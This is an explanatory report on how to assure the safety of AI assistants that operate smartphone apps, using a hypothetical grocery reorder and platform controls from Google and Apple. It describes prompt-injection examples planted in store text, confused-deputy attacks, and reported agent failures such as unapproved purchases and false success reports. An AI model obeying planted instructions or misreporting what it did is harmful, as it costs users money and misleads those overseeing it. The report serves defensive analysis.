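# Assuring the safety of AI assistants that operate smartphones

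## How phone assistants act, and what assurance means

A phone assistant is a general-purpose AI system that carries out tasks on a consumer's smartphone by using its apps and settings. The voice assistants of the 2010s handled a fixed set of requests, such as setting a timer or calling a contact, and engineers wrote code for each one. The assistants that reached consumers in 2026 run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and accept requests that no one specifically programmed them to handle. A user can ask for a ride to the airport or the same groceries as last week, and the assistant opens the right app, goes through the steps and prepares the purchase.

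A phone assistant's wrong tap can immediately spend money, send a message or change a delivery address, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. This risk explains the interest in assurance, a safety engineering term for justified confidence, based on evidence others can examine, that a system meets stated claims about its behaviour. The available evidence depends a good deal on how the assistant operates apps.

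### Reading the screen or calling a function

Screen operation means using an app as a person does, by reading the screen and sending taps, swipes and text. *Android Computer Control*, Google's developer guide to the Android framework of that name, describes a cycle in which the assistant captures a screenshot, infers an action from it, applies the action to the app and starts again. For a grocery order, the first screenshot might show the store app's home page. The model uses that image and the user's request to choose an action, such as tapping the "Orders" tab. Software on the phone turns the choice into a touch at one point on the screen, the app loads a new page, and the assistant takes another screenshot to see the result.

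The second look matters because advertisements pop up, pages load slowly, and a button that was at the bottom of the screen last month may be at the top today. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) describes asking Google's Gemini assistant to order a meal through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini encountered a screen about dark mode and had to leave it before it could search for the restaurant. It then found the dish, picked the right portion size, added it to the cart with a free dessert, and stopped so that Siddiqui could pay.

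An assistant that operates a phone through its screen can leave a series of screenshots with each touch marked, which almost anyone can follow. It is less clear from this record what each touch meant. A tap near the bottom of the screen may have landed on "Continue" or on "Place order", and a checker has to interpret the screenshot to find out, and could misread it in some of the same ways the assistant could. The screenshots also don't show everything. The order itself is kept on the store's servers, and a thank-you page can appear before the bank declines the card.

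The alternative is an app function, a defined action that an app lets an assistant call without using the screen. A grocery app might offer a function called "reorder" that takes an order number and a delivery address. The model chooses the function and fills in the two values, and the app's code places the order. aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an unofficial book on Android's internals, calls this a typed contract, meaning that the app declares in advance what kind of value each input must be. That makes the request easy to inspect. A few lines of ordinary software can compare the address with the ones the user has saved and, if none match, refuse the call before it runs.

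A function's internal behavior is harder to see, because the assistant receives only the reply that the app's code returns. A badly written "prepare order" function could charge the card, for example. Type checks also miss errors of meaning, because the number of the wrong order is still a valid order number.

The two methods also differ in who is in control. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells app developers that they are "fully in control" when they offer functions, and that the assistant is in control when it operates the screen, which requires no change to the app. The same request may be handled either way. Google's user help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains that Gemini uses a connected app, one already linked to the assistant, wherever that can do the job, and otherwise operates the screen. A tester who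 has shown that grocery orders go through correctly by one method has learned rather little about the other.

### The assistants of late 2026

Some phone assistants operate apps through the screen, while others use functions that the apps define. Gemini task automation, which Google also calls screen automation, operates Android apps through the screen. It began in March 2026 with six food and ride apps, and by November 12 Siddiqui counted 114 apps on the list that Google sends to phones, though some do not work with it yet. It prepares food orders, rides and bookings, then stops before checkout. The beta started in the US and Korea, and *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was extended in November to adults in the UK, India and Japan who own certain recent phones. Siri AI, which Apple released in beta with iOS 27 in September, can read what is on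 the screen but acts through functions that apps define under Apple's App Intents system. MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) gives drafting an email, adding ingredients to a list in Reminders and texting a friend in WhatsApp as examples. Since November 3 a developer preview has let any app offer Siri AI its own actions, including placing an order, according to the Apple notice reproduced in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026). These actions are not yet available to the public, and Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that App Store submissions will open in spring 2027. In China, ByteDance's Doubao Phone Assistant has an "operate phone" feature in beta, first on the nubia NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026)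 reports that apps can declare limits on screen operation and that Doubao promises to respect refusals, which matters because it has had a dispute with Chinese app companies.

Google's product names are easy to confuse. Gemini Tasks is a broader service that lets users hand the chatbot errands such as booking travel and calling businesses. *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported its expansion to 184 more markets. Figures about this service do not measure how widely screen operation on phones has spread.

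### A grocery order from request to payment

Google gives "Reorder the groceries I bought last week" as a sample request for screen operation. In a hypothetical version, a shopper bought fourteen items for $62 through a store's app last Tuesday and had them delivered home. The account also holds the address of the shopper's mother, who sometimes gets deliveries. Today the shopper asks the phone to "reorder last week's groceries" and turns to something else. Placing the order then takes eight steps.

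1. The assistant works out which store and which order the shopper means. If the shopper also bought a few things on Friday, two orders fit the request.
2. It opens the store app. On first use the phone asks the shopper to allow this, and if the app has logged the shopper out, somebody has to sign in.
3. It finds Tuesday's order in the purchase history, where similar orders sit one above another and a tap can land a row too low.
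4. It adds the fourteen items to the cart. Milk left there from an abandoned order now makes two lots of milk.
5. It deals with whatever has sold out or gone up in price. The store suggests a similar cereal, which is no substitute at all if it contains nuts and somebody in the house is allergic to them.
6. It sets the delivery time and address. The app may have kept the mother's address from the most recent delivery.
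7. The shopper reviews the cart and pays, unless a stray tap on a "Buy now" button has already skipped this step.
8. The assistant reports the result, and may report success for an order that the store never accepted.

Google warns users that Gemini might tap the wrong item, add the wrong quantity, complete a purchase without permission or wrongly confirm that a task is done. It also warns that items from an unfinished order may stay in the cart.

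Designers have three usual ways of keeping the shopper in charge. A permission allows software to use particular apps, data or device features, either once or on a standing basis. The permission the shopper gives at step 2 is coarse, because it lets the assistant reach the checkout as well as read the order history. A confirmation is the user's approval of one specific action just before the assistant carries it out. Gemini, for example, is meant to ask before it sends a message to a driver or changes a delivery address. In a hand-over, the assistant stops and the user completes a step personally, typically entering a password or making a payment. At step 7, if the shopper only confirms the purchase, the assistant presses the button and the shopper trusts it to buy the cart it described, whereas in a hand-over the shopper presses the button while looking at the store's own total.

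The errors described so far have been accidental, but people can also mislead an assistant deliberately. In prompt injection, someone places text or images in content the assistant reads to make it follow instructions that aren't the user's. For example, a dishonest seller could write in the description of a jar of sauce that assistants must add a gift card to complete any order. The shopper may never see that sentence, but the assistant reads it. The trick can work because the model receives the shopper's request and the store's text as a single input, and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should obey from text that merely looks like instructions. Google says the possible results include an order placed without confirmation, a changed delivery address and messages sent through an app's chat.

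App functions reduce this vulnerability but don't eliminate it, because the replies they return can also contain text from strangers. According to several developers quoted by Tsai, apps in the iOS 27.3 beta can also supply "skills", files of written guidance that Siri AI loads during complex requests. Text written by outside companies then becomes part of the assistant's instructions by design.

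### Promises, evidence and the assurance case

Google gives two different answers about whether step 7 is safe. On its sales page, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, it promises that Gemini "never spends your money" until the user has reviewed the details and confirmed. On its help page, it lists unapproved purchases among the possible mistakes and holds the user responsible for them. Both statements can be true if the first describes the design and the second describes what happens when the design fails. But Google gives no failure rate on either page and does not name the apps it tested. In its launch announcement, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google similarly promises control, transparency and limited access in the main text, but asks users in a footnote to "supervise closely".

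An assurance case is firmer than a promise because it is a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and lists its assumptions. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. A small one for the grocery order might claim that the assistant never pays before the shopper has approved the final cart. The argument would be that every route to payment goes through a hand-over. The evidence might include a description of the software that stops the assistant at payment screens and the logs of several thousand test orders, some with planted instructions. One assumption would be that this software recognises every payment button in the store's app. If the store adds a one-tap "Buy now" button that the software doesn't recognise, a reader can see which assumption has failed and that the claim no longer holds.

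Evidence of capability is only part of what assurance requires. Siddiqui's meal order shows that Gemini could complete one such task in one app on one day. A large trial would provide more evidence, but suppose an assistant finished 95 of 100 reorders correctly. The success rate would be the same whether the other five were half-filled carts, which would each take the shopper a minute to fix, or deliveries to the wrong house. Nor does a weaker model make an assistant safer. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) judged Siri AI's models to be well behind the competition, but counted among its advantages that it can retrieve data from, and act in, the apps people use every day. The damage an assistant can do depends at least as much on that access as on how capable it is.

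Security is also narrower than assurance, because it deals only with attackers and unauthorised access. Gemini runs the app it is operating in a separate virtual window, which Google presents as a way of keeping Gemini out of the rest of the phone. That does not prevent the second lot of milk, which is a mistake made by a permitted assistant in a permitted app, without any attacker or breach. The claim about payment does need security, since a successful prompt injection would defeat it, but it also needs much more.

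People need this evidence for different reasons. Google calls monitoring the most important way for a user to guard against risk, but much of the feature's appeal is that it works in the background, so the user has to judge when it is all right to look away. A phone maker such as Samsung or Motorola sells devices that run an assistant built on another company's model. The grocery app's developer will get the complaint about the milk, perhaps without knowing that an assistant was operating the app. Regulators need more than a company's description of its own product to make decisions, and those decisions affect where people can use these assistants. Apple (2026), for example, is keeping Siri AI out of China while it works through regulatory requirements there.

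Assistants also affect people who never chose to use one. The shopper's mother may find fourteen items on the doorstep, and a driver may act on a message that no person wrote. Siri AI can search a friend's old texts when its user asks for a restaurant the friend once recommended. None of these people granted a permission or saw a confirmation, so a safety claim based only on what the user approved does not cover them.

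## Deciding which claims need evidence

No test can settle whether an assistant is safe, because "safe" doesn't specify what would count as a failure. Tests can refute a narrower claim that covers one kind of action and limits how often it may go wrong. The first step in writing such claims is to list what the assistant can do.

### Grading the actions

The list for the grocery order has to include actions the shopper never requested, because an assistant operating the store's app can press almost any button in it. The assistant may also leave the app, for example to get a sign-in code from the messages app if the store has logged the shopper out and texts one.

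| Action | Can someone undo it? | Cost if wrong | Data exposed | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an item to the cart | Yes, with a tap, until payment | None yet | Very little | Nobody |
| Change the delivery address | Yes, until the driver sets off | A lost delivery | A home address | Whoever lives there |
| Join a membership | Usually, if the shopper notices | A recurring fee | Contact details | Anyone sharing the card |
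| Pay | Often only through a refund | $62 | Card and order details | The store and the driver |
| Open a text message | No | None | A private conversation | The sender |

The worst entry in a row matters more than the average. Adding up the scores might rate opening a message as harmless because it costs nothing, but the exposure is permanent and partly affects someone who never agreed to it.

Reversibility is the hardest column to fill in. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with three grades: immediately reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. After workshops with 12 experts, they added two more, for actions that must be reversed before a deadline and for actions that get harder to reverse as a process moves on. For instance, a customer can easily cancel an order before it ships but has to return it afterwards.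 They also asked what a reversal leaves behind, such as a confirmation email, and whether the user can tell that an action worked. For example, someone who turns off the garden watering by phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

Even with these definitions, two trained annotators chose the same reversibility grade only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95% of the time on an action's overall impact, which they rated by whether they would let an assistant do it unprompted, would want to confirm it first, or would insist on doing it themselves. "Reversible" is therefore too loose a word for an assurance case. A specific claim such as "The shopper can cancel free of charge within ten minutes" leaves much less room for disagreement.

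Few of the steps in an errand need this much attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by AI agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were software engineering, so the share on phones may well differ. But a rare, serious action can look just like a trivial one. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for an agent that handles a "Confirm Delete" button the same way as "Next". Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem. In two established datasets, Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated just 7.8% and 1.9% of sampled tasks as having even a moderate impact.

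### Two existing lists of risks

A designer working from scratch will forget things, so published lists are a useful check. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of unsafe behaviour and MobileRisk, a benchmark of 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe. Its taxonomy sorts the unsafe sessions into ten categories, grouped by whether the problem starts with the user or the assistant.

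| Category | Starts with | Example on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | User | Getting round access restrictions to obtain hidden information |
| Prompt injection | User | Obeying "delete all emails" without checking for permission |
| Harmful content | User | Opening offensive material when asked to find "extreme content" |
| Destructive operations | Assistant | Deleting important files during a "quick clean" |
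| Privacy violations | Assistant | Opening a page of ID details just to check contact information |
| Security evasion | Assistant | Going deep into system settings to reach Gmail, and turning off notifications |
| UI manipulation | Assistant | Mistaking an advertisement for part of the task and following its link |
| Resource abuse | Assistant | Tapping and swiping endlessly after failing to read a message |
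| Compliance violations | Assistant | Trying to preview unreleased films or documents |
| Over-automation | Assistant | Closing necessary system alerts during an "auto-clean" without asking |

The categories need some care in use. Sun and colleagues treat prompt injection as a user-side risk and define it as hidden instructions in the user's input, but the dishonest sauce seller is a third party whose text the assistant comes across in the store. A safety case based only on their definition could miss that seller. Over-automation, privacy and compliance make up about half of the unsafe sessions, but the researchers chose those proportions to reflect severity and likelihood, so they don't show how often each problem occurs on people's phones.

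Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* defines excessive agency as giving a language model more power over other systems than it needs. The harms it lists are unauthorised access to files, leaks of personal data, hijacked functions such as texting or in-app purchases, and overloaded apps or servers. Most of the examples involve an attacker who manipulates the model. The guide advises developers to require a person's approval before the model deletes data, buys something, sends a message or changes a critical setting.

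The two lists overlap a good deal, but they lead to different claims. An annotator applies a MobileRisk category to something that happened during a session. Excessive agency is a design flaw, which a grocery assistant has as soon as it gains access to text messages it doesn't need, even if it never opens one. The MobileRisk category leads to a claim that the assistant rarely reads messages, while excessive agency leads to a claim that it can't. The claim that it can't is stronger when a designer can achieve it, because it doesn't depend on the model choosing well each time.

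Neither list properly covers quiet errors, which are ordinary mistakes that set off no alarm and leave a plausible result. Suppose the assistant orders almond milk instead of oat milk. There is no attacker or breach, and the shopper may have approved the cart. None of the ten MobileRisk categories fits well. Sun and colleagues' guidelines include "safe failure", in which the assistant fails without side effects, leaks or damage, but a delivery of the wrong milk is a side effect. Their annotators kept about 18% of sessions, discarding those that were incomplete, contained personal information or involved unsafe behaviour they couldn't clearly define. That is sensible for a benchmark that needs firm labels, but it probably removes many of the ambiguous cases.

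### Quiet errors in ordinary tasks

Errors were common in at least one early product. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, on 100 everyday tasks with its safeguards turned off. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. None of these involved an attack. The error rate is for a model nearly two years old, but the same types of error still occur.

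*MobileWeave* (2026), which covers the training of phone agents, uses the term "attribute error" for cases where an agent finds the right object but gets an amount, a time or a piece of text wrong. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent submitting an order for two copies when the user wanted three. Agents also make errors that a person would be unlikely to make. In Android tests in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), agents opened an image containing the information they needed, left before it had fully appeared, and typed invented expenses or recipes into another app. This pattern accounted for 11.8% of the classified screen-operation cases.

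The assistant's own report is poor evidence that any of this has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded an outcome on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them, about three quarters. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), whose tasks involved office files rather than phones, 111 of 125 failures were silent in this way. *ClawBench* (2026) describes a case closer to the grocery order. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took almost 13 minutes to assemble a McDonald's order on DoorDash, then submitted it without a required field, so the restaurant never received it. A claim about groceries therefore has to refer to what the store recorded.

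### Five claims for the grocery order

The limits in the following claims are invented. They are stricter where a mistake is harder to undo or lands on someone else.

1. At most 1 in 1,000 orders that the store accepts contains a product or quantity that differs from last Tuesday's without the shopper's approval. This assumes that the purchase history is accurate and that the app marks every substitution.
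2. At most 1 in 100,000 orders goes to an address other than the one the shopper named or, if the shopper named none, Tuesday's. This assumes that silence means "the same place as before", and that the app displays the address the driver will receive.
3. At most 1 in 1,000,000 errands starts a membership, free trial or repeat order that the shopper didn't request. This assumes that the tester inspects the account afterwards, since a free trial adds nothing to today's total.
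4. At most 1 in 1,000,000 errands leads to a charge before the shopper has approved the items, the address and a maximum price. This assumes that the assistant's software recognises every way to pay. The price has to be a maximum because the store may weigh loose fruit after the order is in.
5. At most 1 in 100,000 errands captures the text of a private message, apart from a sign-in code that the shopper allowed the assistant to fetch. This assumes that the logs include every screenshot and that testers check them for notification banners, which can expose a message without the assistant opening it.

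The claims have to be separate because an assistant can satisfy one and break another in the same errand. In a Washington Post account reprinted by the NZ Herald, a columnist asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It found some for $5.99 at a store with a $20 minimum order, then bought a $13.19 dozen on Instacart without asking. The order came to about $31 with fees and tip, but Operator reported a total of $19.68. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Operator did decline an offer of Instacart membership. It therefore satisfied the third claim and broke the fourth, and a single safety score would not show the difference.

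Separating the claims also makes it clear which part of the design supports each one. When Gemini reaches checkout, Google shows a notification asking the user to complete the order in the app. This hand-over directly supports the fourth claim, but it supports the claims about items, addresses and memberships only if the shopper reads the cart carefully. Test results also need to be matched to individual claims. OpenAI reported that a later version of Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that called for it, and in 100% of the financial transactions among them. The second figure applies to payment but does not cover sending a message or changing an address.

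A claim that an agent respects privacy can be tested against a numerical limit. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation apps that record everything an agent types into a form, even if it never submits the form. They divided personal data into items the agent could use freely and items that needed the user's permission, then planted unnecessary requests, such as an optional box for a date of birth. The best of five models completed 82.8% of the tasks, but no model completed more than 47.6% with a privacy score of at least 0.7 out of 1. The imitation food-delivery app had the most tempting requests to hand over contact details a second time, and the models' average score for resisting them was 40%.

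These results concern what the agents typed, and Tang and colleagues note that they didn't test disclosure through messaging. The fifth claim is about what an assistant reads, so a tester would need a record of its screenshots as well as its typing.

### A small rate on a million phones

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one million phones each run ten errands a week. If 1 in every 10,000 errands has a fault, those ten million errands produce 1,000 faults a week. One user, at 520 errands a year, would see a fault about once in 19 years and could reasonably call the assistant reliable, even though the company would see about six faults an hour from the same assistant.

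If all ten million errands were grocery orders, the limits above would allow 10,000 orders a week with the wrong contents, 100 deliveries to the wrong address and 10 unapproved payments. The wrong orders may be tolerable if shoppers can easily get a refund. The unapproved payments are harder to defend, even though they are a thousand times rarer, especially if each one empties an account. A limit on frequency therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the size of each loss, such as a cap on what the assistant may spend.

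An average fault rate also hides when the faults occur. People make mistakes more or less independently, but a million copies of one assistant can all make the same mistake on the afternoon a store moves its "Buy now" button. If a fault rate looks acceptable over a year, almost all of the faults could still have affected one store's customers on a single day. A claim should therefore specify which apps and versions it covers, and over what period.

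### Who sets the limit

At present the choice falls largely to the company that makes the assistant. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sets no specific risk tolerances, whereas developers in other high-risk industries must show that risk falls below an acceptable threshold. The company knows its product best, but it also gains from fewer interruptions and may, like Google, leave the user responsible for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the policy themselves. That works for a shopper willing to risk the wrong cereal to save time, but less well for the shopper's mother or the friend whose message the assistant reads, because they have no access to the settings. Limits on harm to other people need to come from someone who is also accountable to them, most plausibly a regulator.

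Whoever sets the limit also has to decide what to measure it against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes comparative arguments, which justify a system by its performance against a baseline, from threshold arguments, which show that the remaining risk is acceptable in itself. The natural baseline for a phone assistant is its user. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on Operator's launch in the newsletter thezvi, judged that with confirmations, people should avoid mistakes in the places that matter at least as well as they would on their own. There are good reasons for this standard. People often order the wrong thing or send groceries to an old address, and holding back an assistant that makes fewer of these mistakes would leave them with more errors.

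However, comparing the assistant's mistakes with people's own is a stricter test than it sounds. It requires measuring how often people make mistakes in the same app, and comparing shoppers working alone with shoppers using the assistant, including when they approve a cart without reading it. Someone who taps the wrong row is looking at the screen and may notice at once, while an assistant working in the background can continue until the wrong item is delivered. A person filling in expenses is also unlikely to invent them because a picture was slow to load. And a shopper would ignore the sauce seller's planted instruction, which could mislead many assistants at once.

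The human baseline seems fair for the first claim, where mistakes cost little money, are easy to see and mostly affect the shopper. The other four need a fixed, stricter limit because they involve money taken without consent, charges that may go unnoticed for months, or people who never chose to use the assistant.

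## Limiting what the assistant can reach

The claim that an assistant can't read private messages is justified only if a barrier keeps the assistant out of the messages app. A tester can examine such a barrier without predicting what the model will do. Phones already have barriers between apps, but their designers built them to solve a different problem.

### Why app permissions fit badly

A phone keeps each app's data separate and requires permission before an app can use the camera, contacts or location. The Android Open Source Project's Android 17 Compatibility Definition lists what a phone must do to count as compatible with that version. It forbids phone makers to let one app read or change files in another's dedicated folder, with exceptions for a few system tools. If a grocery app is carelessly built, the harm is mostly limited to the data and access the shopper gave it.

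An assistant can get past these barriers without breaking them, because it reads the screen and taps buttons as the user would. In a store app where the user is logged in, it can reach the saved card, the address book and the purchase history without touching the app's files. Ordinary permissions apply to whole apps and to features of the phone, so they can't let an assistant see the purchase history while keeping it out of the checkout.

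The barriers also work because apps can't easily combine their data and abilities. A store app without access to text messages can't read them, and a plain messaging app can't buy groceries, but an assistant that operates both apps, perhaps to fetch a sign-in code, can do both. The dishonest sauce seller could then plant a sentence telling assistants to copy the latest text message into the order notes. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the confused deputy in its analysis of phone agents, which takes ByteDance's Doubao assistant as its test case.

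They go further and argue that agents working through the screen inherently violate least privilege, the principle that software should have only the access its task requires. Such an agent has to see the whole screen even to book a ticket, and a private message may appear there at any moment. "Inherently" seems too strong, since a phone can control which screen the agent sees. Google has built Computer Control, Android's framework for screen operation, around that idea.

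### Computer Control, step by step

The Computer Control framework is only for assistants that the phone maker has preinstalled, and they need a privileged permission called ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL. A fraudulent "shopping helper" that the shopper downloads can't get this permission, no matter what the shopper taps.

For an errand, the assistant requests a session and names up to six apps to operate one after another. Android then shows a dialog asking whether the user allows the assistant to automate those apps. The framework triggers this dialog, so the model can't skip it. How often it appears may depend on a setting. 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* describes a beta in which the choices for the Google app were "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Don't allow", with "Ask every time" as the default. A user who picks "Always allow" gives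 standing permission and no longer approves each errand in the dialog.

Android allows one active session at a time. This keeps a second task from changing a shopping cart while the assistant is still filling it, and makes a strange entry in the store's records easier to trace.

Once the user agrees, Android runs the store app on a virtual display, which Google compares to casting, and the assistant takes its screenshots from that display. A friend's message should therefore appear on the phone's physical screen but not in the assistant's screenshots. A tester can check this by sending messages throughout a shopping task and searching the screenshots for them. However, the app still has the user's usual login and payment card.

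The last step is the hand-over, in which the assistant passes control to the user or the user takes it. Google suggests hand-overs for confirming transactions and for content that needs an acknowledgement, but the framework only makes them available. Whether the assistant stops before checkout depends on how its maker designed it.

The six-app limit controls how many apps a session includes, not how sensitive they are. Adding messages, email and a bank to a session that has only the store app gives the assistant far more sensitive access, yet the session is still two apps under the limit. The framework, as Google describes it, also doesn't restrict what the assistant can reach within an app. For the grocery order, it can provide good evidence that the assistant will stay out of the messages app, but almost none that it won't press the membership button.

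### The list of permitted apps

Google further limits which apps Gemini can operate with a list that its servers send to phones. Each entry contains an app's package name (its internal identifier) and the certificate its developer used to sign it. Siddiqui found that Gemini will automate an app only if it matches both. In India, Gemini can operate Zomato and the grocery app Blinkit, which are on the list, but not their rivals Swiggy and Zepto, which aren't.

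The certificate solves a problem that Zou and colleagues demonstrated on Doubao. When they installed counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail and asked the assistant to open those apps, it launched the fakes. Doubao relied on icons, text, package names and links, all of which a forger can imitate. A forger can't sign an app with the real developer's key, so a fake store app fails Google's test. But the certificate only proves who made the app, so it doesn't protect against the sauce seller's planted sentence, which appears inside the genuine app.

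The list includes Slack, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, which are full of private messages, so being listed doesn't mean an app is low-risk. Some listed apps don't work with Gemini yet. The list also changes quickly. Stable Android 17 listed 114 apps on November 12, up from 106 two days earlier on the previous release, and a test version of Android listed 20 more. Google can widen the assistant's reach without the owner installing anything, so an assurance case that refers to "the permitted apps" should give the date of the list. The same arrangement ought to let Google remove an app quickly after a fault.

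### What phone makers must guarantee

Google writes the list, but other companies build most Android phones. The Compatibility Definition sets out what those companies must guarantee. It covers app functions in section 9.8.18, screen recording in section 9.8.2, and other captured data, including screen content, in section 9.8.6. Some of the rules are precise enough to test as written, but others contain phrases that someone has to define first.

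| Rule | What a tester can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Only preinstalled components with the right permission may run app functions (9.8.18) | The phone's software and the permissions it holds | Very little |
| A call must be the direct result of an explicit user action (9.8.18) | A log of each call beside the user's request | Whether the tenth call in the model's plan is still a "direct result" |
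| The user must see which app the assistant is calling and the primary action (9.8.18) | Whether both appear on screen | Which action is primary if a function does two things |
| The phone must not record, project or cast passwords, one-time codes or card details (9.8.2) | Whether a planted card number shows up in the recording | Whether an assistant's screenshots count |
| Screen content needs a protected environment if the phone captures it without clear user intent or a visible indicator (9.8.6) | Whether that environment has direct internet access and can produce logs | Whether one request covers every screen that follows |

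The rule about explicit user action can be read in more than one way. "Reorder last week's groceries" is certainly an explicit action, and the assistant might respond by calling functions to find the order, fill the cart, change the delivery time and accept a substitute cereal. A generous reading would treat all of these calls as direct results of the request, while a strict one would require a separate user action for accepting the cereal, because the model chose to do that. A phone maker could pass or fail the same phone, depending on the reading.

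Section 9.8.2 requires a warning and the user's explicit consent every time a screen casting or recording session starts, including through a company's own software interfaces. It doesn't mention Computer Control, so it's unclear whether a Computer Control session counts as casting. If it does, an "Always allow" setting seems to conflict with the rule. If it doesn't, the ban on capturing passwords and card details may not cover the assistant's screenshots either. Counting it as casting would suit the grocery order fairly well, because the assistant couldn't see the password page and the shopper would have to sign in personally.

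Section 9.8.6 treats anything drawn on the screen, notifications, and the user's taps and typing as sensitive. The protected environment must encrypt this data and have no direct internet access, and the user must be able to erase what it stores. But these requirements apply only to capture "without clear, discrete, user intent" or a visible indicator. Gemini starts a task at the user's request and shows a notification while it works, so a company could argue that its screenshots fall outside the rule. A critic could reply that someone who asks for groceries hasn't formed an intent about every page the assistant will open.

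The Android Open Source Project makes the phone maker responsible for ensuring compatibility wherever Android's compatibility definition or its tests don't address an issue, or are ambiguous or incomplete. The company being tested will therefore often interpret the rule itself, so an assurance case needs to record the interpretation it uses as well as the result.

### Apple's declared actions

Apple sets limits within individual apps. Under its App Intents system, developers describe an app's actions and content in a form that Siri AI can use. For common kinds of action, Apple supplies schemas, standard templates that specify what an action does and what information it needs. *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, an Apple session for developers, presents schemas as the way to let Siri search an app's content and act on it.

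This limits Siri AI to the actions that developers offer. If a store offered a "reorder" action but no "join membership" action, Siri AI would have no membership action to trigger by accident. Apple's schemas also limit which actions developers can offer. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer understands the iOS 27 rules to mean that an app has no support if its data doesn't fit one of Apple's published categories. The iOS 27.3 developer preview relaxes this, according to the Apple notice that Tsai reproduced, but the public can't use the new actions yet.

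Apple's system has other fixed barriers. According to a question Apple lists from one of its developer sessions, an outside app can't call another app's actions directly, and such requests go through Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's automation app. A developer can also choose how much authentication an action needs. The options in *app intents ref*, a community reference, range from always allowed to requiring authentication on the device itself. A store could apply the strictest option to "place order" and leave "show my last order" open. The phone would enforce that choice regardless of the model's output.

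Siri AI's access to information is much broader than the set of actions it can take. Apple (2026) advertises that it is aware of what is on the screen and understands the user's personal context. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* points out that running errands across apps requires deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years.

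Users had trouble limiting that access at first. In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, published a guide, *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access in iOS 27* (Klosowski, 2026). It explains that Siri and the phone's search tool have merged, so someone who pulls down the screen to find a contact now also invokes Siri. According to anoni.net's *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), EFF found that users had to turn off "Show Content in Search" for each app to limit access, and that neither users nor developers could block on-screen awareness. A month later, Adorno (2026) recommended a different switch, "Learn from this App", in *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever*. A careful owner could have followed either recommendation without knowing what Siri could still access.

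Apple replaced much of this with a single list in iOS 27.2, released in October. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the change, which EFF had campaigned for. When the owner adds an app to "Excluded Apps", Siri AI loses access to its content, even when the app is on the screen. If the owner excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read or reply to messages. EFF takes the lost features as a sign that the setting works. They are some evidence, but a better test would be to put an unusual phrase in an excluded app and try every available route to get Siri AI to repeat it.

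An app stays open to Siri AI until the owner excludes it, and the same update gave Siri AI more to read, including voicemails, Safari history and photos attached to messages. Anoni.net infers that excluding a group chat on one phone does not exclude it on the other members' phones. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, another developer forum thread, an Apple product manager confirms that there is no way to restrict access to on-device features alone, so an owner cannot let Siri AI read an app and also require that the data stay on the phone.

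### What is left to the model

Which platform is safer depends on the safety claim. Apple's approach gives stronger evidence that the assistant won't start an unwanted membership, because a tester can read the store's list of actions and check whether any of them starts one. With Gemini, the membership button is on the screen and the model has to avoid pressing it. Android's session restricts access to private messages more during a grocery errand, because the virtual display shows only apps the shopper has allowed, whereas Siri AI can draw on Messages unless the shopper has excluded it.

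Neither platform does much to stop the assistant from choosing the wrong address. The mother's address is a valid choice on the store's screen, and a "reorder" function that accepts any saved address would accept it too. The model has to pick the right address and ignore the sauce seller's instructions, whether they appear in a screenshot or in a function's reply. The platforms can't ensure that it does either, but they can reduce the damage if it fails.

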